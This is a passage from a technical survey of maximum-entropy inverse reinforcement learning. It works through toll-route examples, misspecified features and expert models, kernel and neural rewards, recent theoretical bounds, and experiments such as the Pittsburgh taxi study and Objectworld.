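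The proof of the 1/n rate uses linearity to reduce the sampling error to k numbers, the errors in the recorded feature averages. With a nonlinear reward, the sampling error is the recorded average of R minus its true average, which varies with θ and also affects the curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave the extension to general rewards open.

### A cost that the features miss

Suppose the toll exit in the three-route network has a long queue, which lowers the driver's reward by 10, and the tolls don't affect the reward. The true reward is then −10 for the two-toll route and 0 for the other two. The only feature is the number of tolls.

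| | Free route | One toll | Two tolls | Average tolls | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Careless driver | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.6 | −3 |
| Learner, fitted to either | 55% | 29% | 15% | 0.6 | −1.54 |

Both drivers average 0.6 tolls, so the learner fits the same toll weight of −0.64 to each. It does 1.54 worse per trip than the careful driver and 1.46 better than the careless one. More recorded trips would not change either figure.

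The failure can occur even when the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward. Such a driver splits trips evenly between the free and one-toll routes and joins the queue on the two-toll route about once in 44,000 trips. The model fitted to this driver's average of 0.5 tolls takes the two-toll route 12% of the time, and its true reward averages −1.16.

Now add a second feature that equals 1 at the toll exit and 0 elsewhere. The learner must match the share of trips through the queue as well as the average number of tolls, and these two numbers fix the probabilities of all three routes. The learner's average reward becomes 0 for the careful driver and −3 for the careless one, so the gap closes in both cases. (Each driver avoids one route completely, so finite weights can only come arbitrarily close.)

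Closing the gap does not guarantee correct weights. For the careless driver, the toll weight goes to minus infinity and the queue weight to plus infinity, which describes someone who hates tolls and loves queues. The soft-optimal driver's weights come out correctly as 0 for a toll and −10 for the queue.

### Rewards that are nearly linear

The damage is limited if the features miss only a small part of the reward. Write the true reward of a trajectory as

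R(τ) = c + θ · f(τ) + g(τ),

where c is a constant and the missed part g(τ) always lies between −ε and ε. If the learner matches the expert's feature averages, the first two terms cancel, which leaves

expert's reward − learner's reward = Σ (P_E(τ) − P_L(τ)) g(τ) ≤ ε Σ |P_E(τ) − P_L(τ)| ≤ 2ε.

P_E and P_L are the expert's and learner's distributions over trajectories. The last step holds because the sum of absolute differences between two distributions is at most 2.

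In the queue example, the closest straight line to the rewards 0, 0 and −10 is 2.5 − 5 × tolls. It misses each reward by 2.5, so the bound 2ε is 5. For the careful driver, the absolute differences sum to 0.616, and 2.5 × 0.616 is 1.54, which is exactly the learner's shortfall. If the queue's reward were −1 instead of −10, the shortfall would be 0.154.

Errors in approximating the reward can add up over a trajectory. If the best linear reward differs from the true reward by up to ε per step, the bound on the loss in total reward becomes 2εT for T steps, or 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per step therefore allows a loss of up to 2. More demonstrations reduce the error from imperfect feature matching, but not ε.

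The bound is tighter if the model predicts the expert's behaviour well. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of absolute differences is at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. For the careful driver D is 0.30, so the shortfall is at most 2.5 × 0.78 ≈ 1.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also use the distance between the trajectory distributions when the true reward lies outside the learner's class.

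### One feature for every state and action

With finitely many states and actions, every reward can be written as a linear one, so the restriction may seem to exclude nothing. If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise, the weights are the entries of the reward table.

Any reward is linear if each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, but using these features removes most of what made the method useful. Matching every indicator means taking each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. Only one policy does this in the states the expert visits, so maximizing entropy cannot change the learner's behaviour there. In the toll network, the learner would reproduce the shares of the careful or the careless driver, which behavioural cloning does without any planning.

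Fitting a reward table takes far more data than fitting a few features. In Pittsburgh, a table with 900,000 entries has roughly 600,000 directions that affect behaviour. By the large-sample formula, the table would need about 50 million trips to match the sampling error that 22 features reach with 1,850 trips.

Indicators also prevent the learner from applying what it learned on one road to another. If no recorded trip uses a certain road, its indicator averages zero, and an unpenalised fit pushes its weight towards minus infinity, even if the road is identical to a popular one nearby. The weights cannot be used for a different city, which has none of the same roads. Observing one expert in one environment is also never enough to identify an unrestricted table of rewards.

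### Kernel features

Kernels offer a compromise between a short list of features and a separate weight for everything. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two situations are. For trips that end with x and x′ tolls paid, it might be exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for equal numbers and 0.61 for a difference of one toll. The reward is a weighted sum of similarities to a set of reference points:

r(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

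This is linear in the weights α, so the loss stays convex, although the reward can now bend. To keep the reward smooth, the learner adds a penalty of (c/2)‖r‖², where the norm ‖r‖ grows as the reward becomes less smooth. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

r(x) = (1/c) Σ (ρ_E(x′) − ρ_L(x′)) K(x, x′),

where ρ_E and ρ_L are how often the expert and the learner are in situation x′. The reward is therefore high near situations that the expert reaches more often than the learner.

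With c = 0.01, the model fitted to the careful driver takes the two-toll route on 3.6% of trips, down from 15% with the linear reward. Its shortfall drops from 1.54 to 0.36. A smaller penalty would reduce the shortfall further but make the fit more sensitive to sampling error.

| Tolls paid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 1.39 | 1.70 | −1.05 | −1.59 | 0.00 |

The reward for three tolls is a sensible guess about a route that does not exist in this network, and indicators could not have produced it. The reward for ten tolls is a poor guess because similarity fades with distance. The reward therefore returns to zero far from the data, and the model would assign ten tolls a higher reward than two. Choosing a kernel is another way of choosing features, and it can go wrong in the same way.

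This kernel is equivalent to an infinite list of features. With infinitely many features of bounded total size, the curvature of the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero in some directions, so the 1/n theorem does not apply.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses kernels for games with very large populations, and Alkır and colleagues use them in a consumer-choice model with long-run average rewards. Another compromise is to learn the features from other data and then freeze them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their theory allows pretrained features, so it covers a neural network if only the last layer is fitted to the demonstrations.

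### What a misspecified fit still provides

If the features miss part of the reward, the fit still converges, with unlimited data, to the weights whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the expert's behaviour. That divergence is 0.36 for the careless driver and 0.30 for the careful one. The learner still pays as many tolls on average as the driver, so it gets the same average reward whenever the reward depends only on a price per toll. The worst-case guarantee on log loss also still holds, because it assumes only the driver's average number of tolls.

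However, the toll weight no longer describes the driver. For the soft-optimal driver who minds the queue but not the tolls, the fitted toll weight is −0.83 in the original network. If engineers remove the second junction, so that the toll road leads straight to work without a queue, the same driver uses the toll road on half of all trips, and the fitted weight is 0.

Neither weight transfers to the other network. The weight of −0.83 predicts that the driver will use the rebuilt toll road on 30% of trips, but the actual figure is 50%. On the original network, the weight of 0 gives each route a third of the trips and an average reward of −3.33, while the driver's average is almost 0. If recordings from two environments are available, it is therefore useful to fit them separately and compare the weights. If identifiable weights differ by more than sampling error, the features or the model of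 the expert must be wrong.

### Gaussian-process, neural-network and adversarial rewards

Rusu and colleagues name Gaussian processes and neural networks as replacements for the weighted sum. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel determines how strongly the rewards of similar situations are related. If the kernel is fixed, finding the most probable reward is the same problem as the penalised kernel fit above, and the loss is convex. If the learner also estimates the kernel, for example how quickly similarity fades with distance, the reward is no longer linear in all the unknowns and the loss may not be convex.

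With a neural network, the planning steps stay the same. Only the update to the weights changes, because the gradient of the min-max loss is now

∂L/∂θ = Σ (ρ_L(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) ∂r(s, a)/∂θ.

For a linear reward, the derivative ∂r/∂θ is the feature list f(s, a), which gives the earlier update. Gleave and Toyer point out that treating the problem as maximum likelihood allows any reward differentiable in θ. They add that if the reward is nonlinear, the fit can no longer be justified as maximum entropy with matched features, although it still appears to work well in practice.

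With a nonlinear reward, the learner still matches the expert's averages of ∂r/∂θ when the log-likelihood gradient is zero, so these derivatives act as features. But they depend on the fitted weights, and the true reward may not be a weighted sum of them, so matching them does not guarantee that the learner earns as much true reward as the expert.

The search can also get stuck at a reward that doesn't minimize the loss. Neural networks often use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the reward for a toll is −max(0, w), and the driver averages 0.6 tolls. The loss is lowest at w = 0.64, where it is 0.97. If the search starts at w = −1, the toll's reward is zero, and small changes in w don't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, so the search stays at w = −1, where every reward is zero and the loss is 1.10.

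Adversarial methods look for the reward under which the gap between the expert and the learner is largest, then change the learner's policy to reduce that gap. If the class of rewards being searched contains the true reward and the largest gap is small, the gap under the true reward is also small. This argument also holds for nonlinear rewards. For linear rewards with bounded weights, finding the largest gap only requires comparing k feature averages. For richer classes, the method has to search for the reward with the largest gap, usually by training a network, and may not find it.

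A richer class also makes it easier to find a reward that separates the learner from the recorded trips only because of sampling error. If the class contains every bounded reward table, a learner that leaves no gap must copy the recorded frequencies, as it did with indicators. A small gap also does not mean the reward is right. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* about convergence results for generative adversarial imitation learning (2016). Those results show that the learner's policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert's on average, but do not address whether the method recovers the expert's reward.

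### What recent theory restores

Maximum likelihood has a statistical guarantee that needs neither linear rewards nor a convex problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution and the fitted one is at most

4D + 2e + terms that shrink roughly like log(N)/n.

D is the KL divergence of the best model in the class from the expert, and N is the number of models needed to approximate the class closely. The number e is the difference between the average negative log-likelihood the search reached and the lowest possible value. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much more probable any trajectory can be under the expert than under the best model. In the ReLU example, e is 0.12, so the failed search adds 0.25 to the bound no matter how many trips the learner records.

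Zhang and colleagues analyze the search for the best reward. They use a two-layer network with m hidden ReLUs and random initial weights. If m is very large, the weights can fit the data while changing only slightly, and few units switch on or off. The reward is then almost linear in the weights, with features fixed by the initial weights. For a fixed policy, the loss is convex up to an error of order 1/√m, and they use this near-convexity to show that their algorithm approaches the globally best reward. The number of steps grows like ε⁻⁸ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps.

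This restores convexity by making the network nearly linear. The theorem covers any two sets of weights, but the error can be that small only near the starting values, because doubling all the weights doubles the departure from convexity. The paper also divides the network's output by m. Weights within a distance B of the start can change the reward by at most B/√m, so a very wide network can represent only weak preferences unless B grows with the width.

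*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* estimates the policy first and then computes a reward from it, so the reward does not need to be parameterised. The paper also gives a version of this method for unknown transition probabilities, with separate error terms for the policy, the approximation of the transitions and the algorithm that solves the resulting equations. The difficult step is then fitting the policy, which is again a non-convex search if the policy is a neural network.

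*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) has the most general of these results for the min-max approach. The result covers any convex class of rewards with limited complexity, and it does not assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. A class is convex if it contains the average of any two of its members. Networks of one fixed size usually do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks generally needs a larger network.

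Their learner alternates between acting in the environment for one episode and updating the reward. It adds an entropy-like bonus to the policy's objective and subtracts a penalty proportional to the average squared reward. The penalty adds curvature to the loss directly, so the proof does not rely on the curvature that the soft value provides when the reward is linear. The gap, including the bonus and penalty, is of order 1/K + 1/N after K episodes with N demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the classes.

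Zhou and colleagues warn that this rate does not directly apply to the ordinary performance gap. A rough calculation that ignores the entropy term shows why. If α is the strength of the reward penalty, the part of the bound due to limited demonstrations grows like 1/(αN) as α shrinks, while the penalty can hide a performance gap of order α. The sum 1/(αN) + α is smallest at α = 1/√N, where it equals 2/√N. This argument therefore gives only a 1/√N rate for the ordinary gap, which is slower and of the same order as the lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved for experts who randomise.

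## When the expert does not behave as the model assumes

Even with the right features, the fitted weights describe the expert's preferences only if the expert is soft-optimal. A soft-optimal driver may take a bad route, but takes worse routes less often. Real people also have habits, misjudge odds and ignore distant consequences. How much this matters depends on whether the goal is to imitate someone or to find out what they want, a distinction Skalse and Abate (2022) draw in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For imitation, the learned reward can differ from the person's own as long as it produces the right behaviour.

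### Imitation and preferences

Suppose a person chooses option A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. One feature equals 1 for A and another equals 1 for B. The model's probabilities are proportional to exp(θ_A), exp(θ_B) and 1, so matching the person's averages requires

θ_A = log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 and θ_B = log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41.

Now suppose this person values only B, with a reward of 1, but often chooses A out of habit.

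| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Fitted soft-optimal policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Planner that maximises the learned reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Soft-optimal person who values only B | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.58 |

The fitted policy earns as much as the person, whatever their motives. A planner that maximises the learned reward without the entropy term always picks A and earns nothing. Halving the temperature moves the policy only partway toward that planner, but still lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.24.

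If the person had been soft-optimal, as in the last row, the fit would have returned weights of 0 for A and 1 for B. The planner would then always pick B and earn 1, more than the person does. We cannot tell from the data which case applies, because two weights can reproduce any three frequencies exactly.

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues identified a setting where a planner can safely drop the entropy term. They simulated a helicopter with linear dynamics and a cost quadratic in its state and controls, and generated five imperfect flights by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed to hover. The best controller for the cost learned from these flights had a lower true cost than the flights did. In this setting, the soft-optimal policy is this controller plus noise that averages to zero. Removing the noise reduces the spread of states and actions, which lowers any quadratic cost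 that penalises deviations. In the A, B, C example, removing the randomness instead moves every choice to A.

### When the randomness varies

If the expert is more or less random than the learner assumes, the wrong temperature only rescales the fitted weights, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. Skalse and Abate prove that, for unrestricted rewards, no other error in the model of the expert always preserves this ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the temperature may even depend on the expert's reward, so someone with strong preferences can be more careful than someone with weak ones.

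*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to experts who are soft-optimal for a slightly mistaken version of their own reward. With enough data, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert does. The theory does not cover experts who never randomise.

These results require one temperature for all of a person's choices. Suppose a driver dislikes a toll and a left turn equally, each with a weight of −1, but gives close attention to tolls (temperature 0.5) and little to turns (temperature 2). When two routes differ only in a toll, the driver takes the toll route 12% of the time. When they differ only in a left turn, the driver turns left 38% of the time. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 infers weights of −2 for the toll and −0.5 for the turn. It would accept three left turns to avoid one toll, although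 the driver considers three left turns three times as bad as the toll.

### Systematic errors

Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. In the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or −5 with equal probability, a gambler with the standard payoff weight of 1 might believe that the chance of winning is 80%. The gamble then appears to be worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, so the gambler takes it 60% of the time.

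A learner that knows the true odds values the gamble at −1. It can explain the gambler taking it 60% of the time only with a payoff weight of −0.2, which implies that the gambler prefers to lose money. The fitted policy still matches the gambler's average payoff of −0.2 per choice, but a planner that maximised the learned reward would gamble every time and average −1.

The inferred preference can also reverse when the expert follows another standard model. Suppose a driver chooses between a direct road and a road that leads to two equally good routes. The driver follows the turn-by-turn model of Ramachandran and Amir and takes the second road 60% of the time, because its routes are better by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Under the maximum-entropy model, a road that leads to two routes attracts extra traffic, so a share of only 60% implies that each of those routes is 0.29 worse than the direct road.

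Skalse and Abate prove that the turn-by-turn model is more robust to wrong assumptions about the expert. If in each state the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, a learner that uses this model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever the exact probabilities. This result does not cover the A, B, C example, where the person's most frequent choice is not the best one.

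*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares reward inference with and without the correct model of a person's bias, in random decision problems and a driving environment. Wrongly assuming that people were only noisily rational made inference much worse. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias improved inference a lot, even when the learner assumed the wrong degree of it. Allowing for short-sightedness also helped when the learner assumed the wrong form of it.

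### A slightly wrong discount factor

The discount factor is hard to observe, and researchers often choose it by convention. A nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would, but their later work showed otherwise.

An error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can reverse the sign of a learned weight. Suppose a person can pay 9,000.4 now to receive 10,000 a year later. Money is the only feature, its weight is 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.9. Investing is worth −9,000.4 + 0.9 × 10,000 = −0.4, so the person invests 40% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates a gain of 99.6 units of money, so it can only fit the person's usual refusal by giving money a weight of −0.004.

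The error is this large because two large amounts almost cancel. If the person paid 9.4 to receive 10, investing would again be worth −0.4, and the learner would infer a weight of 1.33, which is wrong by a third but has the right sign.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general version. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They first remove potential shaping and other differences that never affect the ranking, then scale both rewards to the same length. If the reward is unrestricted and actions have any effect, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the distance at 0.5 or more. They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, although the angle between them is 60 degrees.

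The proof uses pairs of rewards that differ only by potential shaping under one discount factor but differ greatly under another. Restricting the reward could exclude such pairs, as both papers acknowledge. A linear reward with few features excludes most of them, but the investment example has only one feature, so linearity alone is not enough. The features and weights must also be small enough that a slight change in discounting cannot outweigh the preferences the learner is trying to infer.

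### Different dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities, again for unrestricted rewards. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies how much performance the learner loses when the reward is linear and the expert acts in a different environment. For example, a car might learn from recordings of a car with different brakes. The learner matches how often the expert visits each state.

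They compare this learner with one whose expert acted in the learner's own environment. The difference in expected reward is at most

γR / (1 − γ)² × d,

where R is the largest reward per step in absolute value. To find d, add up the absolute differences between the two environments' transition probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a slip probability that differs by 1 percentage point gives d = 0.02 and a bound of 1.8, out of a possible return of 10. At 5 percentage points the bound is 9, which rules out almost nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so some environments really do cause losses this large.

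Exact matching may also be impossible. For example, if the expert's best action reaches a goal 90% of the time and the learner's two actions reach it 50% and 60% of the time, no policy can match the expert. Viano and colleagues give a rank test that is meant to show when matching is possible, but it doesn't require probabilities to be nonnegative. In this example, probabilities of −3 and 4 solve their equations, so the test wrongly indicates that matching is possible.

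One remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that can change the learner's dynamics by up to a set distance, which the designer has to choose. The resulting policy is more cautious, and in experiments it performed more steadily than the standard method when the dynamics differed.

### Small errors in the model of the expert

No model of human behaviour is exact, so we need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is not guaranteed for unrestricted rewards. This is partly because their measure of the distance between rewards ignores the strength of preferences. In a simple choice, a driver with a toll weight of −0.01 pays the toll 49.75% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.01 pays it 50.25%. The two drivers behave almost identically, but their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1.

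Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the weights directly and reach one pessimistic and one optimistic result. The pessimistic result is for continuous actions, such as the force on a pedal. For any recorded data, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, but whose true weights are far from the fitted ones. Under the true reward, this person strongly favours the exact recorded actions but almost none of the actions near them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

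The optimistic result limits the error in the weights by the error in the model. With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound for maximum-entropy models. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's choices under the model, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise it. If L has curvature of at least c between θ̂ and the true weights θ*, then

(c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≤ D,

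where D is the KL divergence between the expert's choices and the model's predictions at θ*. The second inequality holds because no model predicts the expert better on average than the expert's own probabilities do. The squared error in the weights is therefore at most 2D/c.

For the overconfident gambler, D is 0.65 and c is 0.42, so the bound on the squared error is 3.1. The actual squared error is 1.2² = 1.44. The bound guarantees that a better model of the gambler would eventually improve the weights, but when the model is this wrong, it still allows a weight to have the reversed sign.

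Hong and colleagues require curvature in every direction for every state and action, though curvature on average is enough for this argument. At a final junction with three turns, the choice depends on at most two differences between the options, so their assumption fails for any linear reward with more than two features.

They also show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because this limit on D also grows with the largest possible reward. For a choice between two actions with rewards up to 1, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91 give a limit of 4.4, which is too high to be useful.

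Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the estimated reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom did not allow for gravity and crashed early. The reward estimate improved as they mixed more of this observed behaviour into the model. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so none tested whether a wrong model distorts the trade-offs between several features.

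### Experts who are always right

An expert can make no mistakes and still not be soft-optimal. If a question has many correct answers and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a soft-optimal tutor at a temperature near zero gives every correct answer equally often, but a real tutor may always give the same one.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that fitting by likelihood can then fail, even with only two candidate rewards and unlimited data. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true reward and 10 are correct under the other candidate. The only answer correct under both is the one the tutor always gives. A learner that assumes the tutor chooses uniformly among correct answers assigns that answer a probability of 9.1% under the true reward and 10% under the other. It therefore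 picks the wrong reward, and nine out of ten of its answers are wrong.

Allowing the tutor any distribution over correct answers does not solve the problem. Suppose that for every question, only "no" is correct under the true reward, while both "yes" and "no" are correct under the other candidate. A tutor who always answers "no" fits both perfectly, so the learner may choose the wrong candidate and answer "yes" to a new question.

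Feature matching handles both cases if each candidate reward is a feature. The tutor scores 1 on both features, so the learner must give answers that both candidates accept, and these are correct. Joshi and colleagues note that Syed and Schapire's game method already bounds the shortfall in this setting at order √(log N/m), for N candidate rewards and m demonstrations. Their own method improves this to log N/m when the demonstrator is always right, however many correct answers there are. It does not try to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution over answers.

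### Several imperfect demonstrators

The maximum-entropy fit treats frequent behaviour as evidence of reward, so a mistake that most demonstrators share looks like a preference. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues showed that their feasible-set method can avoid this error if the demonstrators have different weaknesses. The method relies on a stated limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short.

Two guarantees hold for the set of rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. First, if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the limits are tight, the true optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the set. The second guarantee doesn't need a near-optimal mixture, but it requires that every badly wrong reward violate at least one demonstrator's limit. In some constructed cases, the bound in the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily small while the error of a maximum-entropy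 fit does not shrink.

In one test, 20 portals offered shortcuts across a 20-by-20 grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. At any portal, almost everyone therefore walked past. Kim and colleagues measured how far the true optimal policy fell short of the best under each learned reward:

| Demonstrators | Maximum entropy | Feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.389 |
| 20 | 0.550 | 0.043 |

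The comparison favours the new method, which also receives a baseline policy known or assumed to be worse than the demonstrators. It uses this baseline to choose among the remaining rewards.

With only one demonstrator, the method does not solve the A, B, C example. If only B is valuable, the person falls short of the best by 0.7, so any limit below 0.7 excludes the true reward. A limit of 0.7 or more also keeps a reward that values only A, because that reward implies a shortfall of just 0.5. With random choice as the baseline, Kim and colleagues' selection rule picks the reward that values only A. In practice, the shortfalls are often unknown, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits as settings of the algorithm.

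### The case for feature matching

The performance guarantee and the worst-case guarantee on log loss hold even if the expert is careless, superstitious or wrong about the odds, because neither assumes anything about how the expert makes decisions. Both guarantees apply to the fitted policy, so a designer who only wants to imitate or predict the expert can treat the weights as settings that make the policy match the expert's feature averages.

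When Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in 2008, they also presented it as a principled way to handle imperfect behaviour, describing their driving data as "inherently noisy and imperfect". In the 2010 helicopter test, maximum-margin planning performed badly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal.

The performance guarantee still depends on the discount factor. Matching the expert's features discounted at 0.9 gives the learner the same total reward as the expert only if rewards are also discounted at 0.9. At that rate, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2.87 ten steps later have the same value. At 0.99, the later reward is worth 2.59 times as much as the immediate one, so a learner that collects one where the expert collects the other no longer matches the expert's total.

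Matching also reproduces the expert's mistakes. To do better than the overconfident gambler, a learner needs information that the recorded choices do not contain, such as the gambler's beliefs about the odds or a designer's knowledge that people prefer more money to less.

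## Experiments with real and simulated behaviour

Experiments can test the premises behind the guarantees for linear rewards, such as whether people choose routes as a soft-optimal driver would and whether a short list of features covers what they care about. They cannot confirm or refute the guarantees themselves, because those are theorems. In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it, but with real people they can usually check only how well the learned reward predicts behaviour.

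### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They fitted the 22 reward weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested the models on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

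| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-by-turn, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn-by-turn, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

In the third column, the maximum-entropy model scored 2.23 percentage points higher than the next-best model, a difference of about 165 trips. This is statistically significant but small. The turn-by-turn model achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the fastest route, so most of the benefit comes from learning the weights, and much less from how maximum entropy assigns probabilities.

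On a deterministic road network, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route is the one with the highest reward. The second and third columns therefore test only which route each model ranks first. The last column tests the probabilities, and there the maximum-entropy model made the recorded trips about 2.9 times as likely, on geometric average. (The paper's text says that these were training trips and the table's caption says test trips. With 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, the two figures should be close.)

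This advantage may come partly from the limited set of paths that Ziebart and colleagues used for fitting. If they also calculated the maximum-entropy model's probabilities within that set, while the turn-by-turn model spread its probability over every path, the comparison is biased towards maximum entropy.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the 2008 method as choosing among about five routes from a mapping service. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because treating five routes as equally likely would give a log-probability of −1.6. If the −6.85 refers to the limited set, that set must have held hundreds of paths per trip.

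No model could have predicted every taxi trip. In the companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route ever got more than eight votes, and 15 of the students changed their choice with the time of day or the weather, neither of which was among the 22 taxi features.

The taxi study tests the model of behaviour on real drivers, who had no reason to follow it. It doesn't test whether the weights match the drivers' own preferences, because nobody measured those separately. It also doesn't test transfer, because all the trips came from the same group of drivers in the same city.

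### A simulated helicopter

In the 2010 helicopter experiment, Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function from five noisy flights of 100 time steps each. The features were the squares and products of the state variables and of the controls, such as the squared distance from the hover point. The best controller for the learned cost had a lower true cost than the flights it was learned from.

The soft-optimal policy matches the flights' averages for all these features, so it has the same average cost as the flights under any quadratic cost. The best controller is the same policy without its random noise, and removing the noise cannot raise a quadratic cost that penalises deviations.

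Suppose the controller halves the distance to the hover point at each step. Wind then adds a random push with variance 0.03, and the policy's own randomness adds another with variance 0.06. The mean squared distance d settles where d = 0.25d + 0.09, which gives 0.12. Removing the policy's randomness lowers d to 0.04 and the mean squared control action from 0.09 to 0.01. Any cost that puts positive weights on these two quantities therefore falls too.

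Both steps can fail for other costs. Suppose the true cost counts collisions with a mast at the hover point. Two policies with the same mean squared distance can then hit the mast at different rates, and a steadier controller may hit it more often. With nonlinear dynamics, the soft-optimal policy is not necessarily the best controller plus harmless noise.

The experiment shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. It provides little evidence about human pilots, because the demonstrator was a linear controller with added noise.

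### Pursuit games and a car mechanic

The pursuit games in the same paper are a better test of causal entropy. Three agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeed with a fixed probability between 20% and 100%, and each agent likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. A fleeing agent sometimes helped its pursuer corner a third agent that the pursuer wanted more.

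Ziebart and colleagues estimated the preferences of simulated agents from five sequences of 40 steps in each of six settings, then predicted the actions in a sixth sequence. The causal-entropy model consistently predicted better than the older approach, which overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes. The agents followed neither model, since they planned optimally up to a randomly drawn time horizon. The comparison therefore supports the theoretical case for causal entropy, but it used only one test sequence per setting.

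In a third simulation, a mechanic tests and replaces parts until a car starts. The reward has three features: the customer's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal-entropy model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model that counted past actions, even when trained on a tenth of the data. This fits the expectation that a reward with few weights needs fewer demonstrations, but counting past actions is a weak baseline.

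### Grid worlds that a linear reward cannot represent

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced Objectworld, a test that many later papers reuse. Coloured objects are scattered on a 32-by-32 grid, and the features measure the distance to the nearest object of each colour. A square's reward is positive if it is within 3 squares of colour 1 and within 2 squares of colour 2, negative if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise.

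If the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, a weighted sum of separate terms for the two colours cannot reproduce them:

| | Near colour 2 | Not near colour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near colour 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Not near colour 1 | 0 | 0 |

In any such sum, being near colour 2 adds the same amount in both rows, but here it adds 2 in the first row and 0 in the second. The best fit is off by 0.5 in every cell. Adding one feature, equal to 1 when a square is near both colours, would make the reward exactly linear.

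Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by how much true reward a planner loses when it maximises the learned reward instead. With 16 or more example paths, their Gaussian-process reward did as well as the true reward. The linear maximum-entropy method improved with more examples but stayed worse, including on new grids. Many of the demonstrations came from a soft-optimal policy, so in those tests the linear method's only false assumption was about the features.

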